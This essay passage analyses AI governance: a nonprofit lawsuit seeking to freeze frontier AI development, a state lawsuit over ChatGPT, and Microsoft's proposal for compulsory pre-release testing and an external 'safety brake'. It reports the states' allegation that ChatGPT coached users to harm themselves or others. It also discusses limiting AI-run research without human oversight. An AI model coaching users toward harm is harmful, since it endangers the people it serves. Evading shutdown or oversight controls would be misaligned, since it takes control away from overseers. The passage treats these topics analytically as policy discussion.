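Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community's health or comfort.

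Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has warned of "civilization destruction". The complaint also quotes Anthropic's warning, in a document it filed before selling shares, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

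The nonprofits reject the idea that the industry has a right to regulate itself, and they aren't trying to enforce any company's principles. The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but weaker evidence that a particular practice broke the law, since someone can sincerely believe both that a technology is dangerous and that careful companies should build it.

A successful case could discourage such warnings. If lawyers can use a chief executive's honest estimate to shut down the company, other chief executives will stop giving estimates. Securities law limits this effect, because a company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks even if its lawyers would prefer silence.

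The nonprofits may also have to defend their right to sue. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under this California law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice. By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

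Governments don't face the same obstacle. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Claims Journal. The states want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If a court granted that order, a judge would have to decide what "aligned with human values" means, which is at least as hard as deciding what "fair" means.

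### Microsoft asks for compulsory testing

In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* proposed that governments should have to test the most advanced models before a company can release them. Companies would still run their own tests, and qualified third parties would check less dangerous systems, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

Microsoft also wants governments to limit how far AI can carry out AI research without human oversight. It wants legislators to give governments powers in advance, from demanding information up to restricting a developer's access to computing power. For the riskiest systems, it proposes a "safety brake" outside the developer's AI model that could pause or shut down unauthorised activity.

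This is a significant concession from a company that has spent years building its own review system, because it accepts that some decisions could become too important for a private company to make alone. Government testers who could question a developer, judge the model and block its release would also meet Bovens's test much better than any of the voluntary schemes.

The proposal suits Microsoft in some ways. Compulsory tests would bind its competitors too, and a large company that already has a red team and a review office could meet them more cheaply than a startup. This is a reason to look closely at the details, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Microsoft wants governments to have the final say over requirements but to build on the standards and practices that industry is already developing. If the testers borrow their definitions of harm from the companies, Metcalf and colleagues'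 objection will apply to them as well.

Compulsory testing would also cover only a few models. The loan screener is far from the frontier of AI, so no government would test it before release under this plan. Loan applicants would still depend on the bank's assessment, the developer's honesty and, in Europe from December 2027, an authority with time to read what the bank sends.
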